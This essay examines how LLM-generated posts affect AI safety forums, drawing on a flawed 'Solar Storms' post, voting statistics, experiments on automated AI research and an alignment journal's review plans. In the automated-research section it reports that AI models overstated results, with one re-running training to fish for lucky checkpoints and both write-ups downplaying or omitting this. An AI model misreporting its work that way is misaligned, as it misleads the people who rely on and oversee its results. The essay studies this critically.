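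There is less evidence that employers and funders use forum posts to judge newcomers. In the Alignment Journal's announcement of its boards, the biographies of Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet link to their LessWrong and Alignment Forum profiles next to their academic publications. All four are established researchers, but the links suggest that a forum record has some professional value. Rethink Priorities' staff said they hired mainly on test tasks, so a good record may matter more for getting noticed than for getting the job. Posts can also bring in money. One LessWrong reader began paying an author because of a single post about solar storms, even though much of the physics in it was wrong.

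### The "Solar storms" post

croissanthology (2026), in *Solar Storms*, argued that a severe storm could destroy many of the large transformers that electricity grids depend on. A replacement takes two to four years to build, but a device costing about $500,000 could protect a transformer. The post ended by thanking a funder, Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the research, and a website for last-minute fact-checking. A LessWrong moderator curated it as an example of a well-researched post full of facts, and subscribers received it by email.

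Readers soon found mistakes. Jeffrey Heninger, who had worked on fusion physics, objected to a diagram by Google's Gemini that showed electric currents in the upper atmosphere at the wrong latitudes. When croissanthology asked the model to correct it, the result was worse. Heninger then sent the post to Jason Derr, a space physicist who studies auroras, and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong".

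For example, croissanthology had treated the direction of the solar wind's magnetic field as a coin flip, although physicists can largely work it out. Heninger agreed with the main point, that solar activity can have major effects on power grids. But croissanthology also had the impression that there was surprisingly little research on the subject, and Heninger passed on a list of 11 papers from Derr as a starting point. Someone who relies on a model to search the literature may have no way of noticing what it failed to find.

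In the comments on *Solar Storms*, Gwern said the post was worthless to him, except perhaps as a source of links, because he couldn't tell which claims anyone had checked. croissanthology replied that the known errors were mostly fixed. Gwern had hoped not to get that answer, because he thought each error was evidence against the whole method and that fixing errors one at a time wouldn't improve it. He suggested that people who post such work publish their prompts, so that readers could rerun them on a model they trust.

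A moderator defended the post, noting that almost none of the text was generated. The moderator saw little difference between taking facts from a model and taking them from newspaper articles without checking the original sources, doubted that Gwern had learned nothing, and invited him to bet against some of the post's historical claims. Another commenter answered that newspapers have fact-checkers and fire people who invent things. Readers also know roughly how newspapers go wrong, but they don't know this about models.

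The moderator is right that the post wasn't worthless, since its main point held up when an expert read it. The reply about newspapers is also right, and it matters more for a curated post because many people will assume the post is reliable. The moderator who curated the post said that in future they would think harder about which subjects might contain hard-to-check errors, and be clearer about how much they themselves knew.

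croissanthology thought that the core of the post still stood, but regretted not asking experts first. They added a warning at the top and planned to keep it there until several specialists had approved a new version. The copy that subscribers had received by email had no warning.

No rule about generated text would have stopped this post. A detector would not have flagged it, and LessWrong's March 2026 policy allows posts to include facts that a model found. The correction depended on a reader who knew enough to be suspicious and had a friend in the right field.

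### Four kinds of damage

The evidence is strongest for errors that go unnoticed because the writing looks competent. *Solar Storms* is one example. The moderator Raemon also reported seeing obviously generated posts with about 20 karma, and described a member who had presented an LLM-written comment as decent. After others objected, the member agreed that the comment meant less than it had first seemed to. These cases show that such errors happen on LessWrong, but not how often.

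Voting exposes an error only if some voters can recognise it. The chance that none of 50 voters notices is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) if one voter in 100 can recognise the error, and about 1 in 70,000 if one in five can. Posts about AI should therefore get better scrutiny on these forums, where more voters know the subject, than posts about power grids. But alignment research also borrows from statistical physics, moral philosophy and economics, and a forum may have few experts in those fields. One commenter on *Solar Storms* proposed a separate vote on whether a post's information is mostly correct, because an expert's upvote currently looks the same as one from someone who liked the writing.

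The case that generated text creates false impressions of agreement rests mainly on argument. If ten commenters get their opinions from similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between their errors. With ten commenters and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.8. Adding 90 more commenters raises it only to 2.0. People who read the same blogs also share mistakes, so the correlation was never zero, but widespread use of a few models could raise it a lot. *Solar Storms* gives a small real example. croissanthology said that the post had been through several AI fact-checkers, and the errors survived them all. Sockpuppet votes can make false agreement look stronger still.

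Some attentive readers say they have given up on such posts, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The commenter who defended newspapers usually draws no conclusions from a post if a model did much of the research or writing. They think parts of it are probably right, but finding out which parts takes too much work. Another reader of *Solar Storms* said the errors had heavily undermined their trust in how it was produced, even if the author had since corrected them.

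Careful readers have the most reason to leave, because checking a bad post's references can take an afternoon, while skimming it takes a minute. Their departure would also let more errors through. If it cut the share of voters who could recognise a mistake from one in 100 to one in 200, the chance that 50 voters would all miss it would rise from 61% to 78%.

The loss of unknown newcomers is the hardest to observe, because people whose work was never read leave little trace. eggsyntax points out in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* that many more people have been fooled into believing they made a breakthrough with an LLM than have actually made one. A reader who knows this has good reason to skip a stranger's post about a new theory of alignment. Forums and preprint servers have plainly made entry harder, but any estimate of how many good researchers they have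 lost would be a guess. The loss could still be serious in a young field that wants people from mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy, who usually arrive without a reputation in the field.

### Research that the rules might keep out

Strict rules could also deprive AI safety of useful work by machines. The member who complained that LessWrong's labels would put readers off automated alignment research also thought the people best at producing it might not be established on the forum. If so, labelling would push their work elsewhere.

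A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research cheaply enough to justify skipping a human expert, who could check the result and either write it up or vouch for it. The moderator also thought it more than 80% likely that AI companies would produce such research first. The member answered that the automated papers they had seen online came from academics.

LLMs already do all the research and writing for *Mirror*, a journal about how AI models work. When the Alignment Journal's staff came across it, they asked whether anyone was getting value from it.

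Mathematics gives the member's side its best examples. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. In December, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that Anthropic's Claude had settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and that a formal version had also passed computer checks. A forum that rejected a proof like these because of its prose style would be making a serious mistake.

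Attempts to automate AI research have gone much less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

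Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. A forum reader who sees only the best score can't detect this. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better, but still didn't match it.

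*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. The agents debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded one a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale of 1 to 6. One of them objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

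Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when early tests failed. The two experiments therefore point to different conclusions about how honest automated research is, perhaps because Epoch's models had a score to beat. Both show that an expert has to check the work. The agents' own AI reviews included many of the human experts' criticisms, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. Such reviews might help moderators find weak papers, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviews would also help identify a good one.

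Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. Models have improved since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

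### Which safety claims can a computer check?

The difference between the mathematics and the AI research has a lot to do with checking. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, distinguish tasks whose success is easy to verify from research in which people have to decide what to test, what would count as an answer and when to start again. AI safety includes both kinds of work, and many posts mix them:

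| Safety claim | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about an idealised agent | Every step of a formal proof | Whether real AI systems fit the assumptions |
| A training method reduces bad answers on a test | The score, by running the code again | Whether the test measures anything important |
| A model deceived its users in an experiment | Whether the behaviour recurs, if the model is still available | Whether "deceived" is the right description |
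| A certain part of a model causes a behaviour | What happens when researchers change that part | Whether the explanation leaves something out |
| Future AI systems will resist correction | Little, beyond any formal steps in the argument | Almost everything |

Only the first row comes close to mathematics, and even there the proof may be about an agent that nobody will ever build. A forum could reasonably accept a Lean proof from an unknown author or an agent once the file passes the checker and somebody confirms that the formal statement matches the claim in the post. For the next three rows, it could require code that others can run and a full list of the runs. That would address the fishing for results in Epoch's experiment, provided the author listed the runs honestly.

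Rerunning the code wouldn't be enough to evaluate the papers in Kirgis's experiment. An agent had written one script to reproduce all its results, but the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and the conclusions. The last row of the table contains many of the questions people argue about most on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. On those questions, a generated post competes for the same scarce expert attention as everything else, and a false rejection is hard to tell from a correct one.

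### Journals, replications and private groups

Researchers who lose patience with open forums have other places to go. The alignment journal that MacKinlay and Riedel announced in March 2026 relies on paying experts to read carefully, and its founders expect to spend roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one proposed scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. An excellent review delivered within two weeks would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Forum readers rarely get such a summary, though it would help them decide what to read.

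The journal's staff plan to let authors and reviewers use LLMs freely and to hold them responsible for the result. The staff have found that easily detected AI text is usually poor, so they may give editors a detector's score as a reason to look more closely, but they won't reject a paper because of the score alone. This policy suits automated research better than a ban would, as long as the journal can afford enough reviewers.

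Paid review can't replace a forum at anything near the same scale. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. At that price, reviewing the 507 posts that LessWrong accepted in February 2026 would have cost about $1.5 million. Their ambitious target is to publish papers about a month after submission, whereas an established forum member can publish the same day.

The journal also has a much narrower scope. Its editors will normally decline benchmark papers, capability tests that offer no theoretical advance, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They are unlikely to review work on AI governance for now. When a commenter asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that isn't yet clear even to its author, a team member replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal. Forums are a good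 place for half-formed ideas, some of which later become papers.

Outsiders may also find the journal harder to get into. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Papers must normally already be on an accepted preprint server. For many authors that means arXiv, where most first-time submitters now need an endorsement.

A commenter suggested that authors stake money on their submissions not being slop, and later proposed asking this only of people who say they are independent researchers. That would put the whole burden on those with the least institutional support. Another commenter pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that waives its fee of about $700 for almost anyone who asks. As far as this commenter knew, slop hadn't overrun the journal, and rejection by editors seemed to be enough to prevent that.

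Expert review can also be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The alignment journal's founders hope to do better by matching papers with reviewers more carefully. Reviewers will discuss papers in confidence, which encourages frankness but means readers can't follow a dispute the way they could with *Solar Storms*. The founders admit that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out who was responsible.

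Replication, in which other researchers repeat an experiment, would catch some errors that readers and reviewers miss. A score chosen from the luckiest of ten runs would probably fall when someone else ran the method. But the alignment journal won't publish replications at first, because its staff want to start with a narrow, theoretical scope. One of them also thought replications mattered less in AI than in the physical sciences. Automated research weakens that argument, because a reader can no longer assume that a person watched the experiment and would have noticed something odd. Replication is slow, though, and repeating a large experiment can take thousands of dollars of computing. Replication also can't settle claims about AI systems that don't exist yet.

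Meetings and private groups avoid most generated text by limiting who takes part. More than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners attended the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), where they could question one another face to face. People who can't travel or don't get an invitation miss those conversations, and later researchers can't learn from anything nobody writes down.

A private online group costs less and can still discuss unfinished work frankly, but its members see fewer objections from outside. If one person in 100 could recognise a particular error, a group of ten has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. A group of specialists would do much better on its own subject, but ten alignment researchers reading *Solar Storms* together would probably not have included anyone who knew a space physicist.
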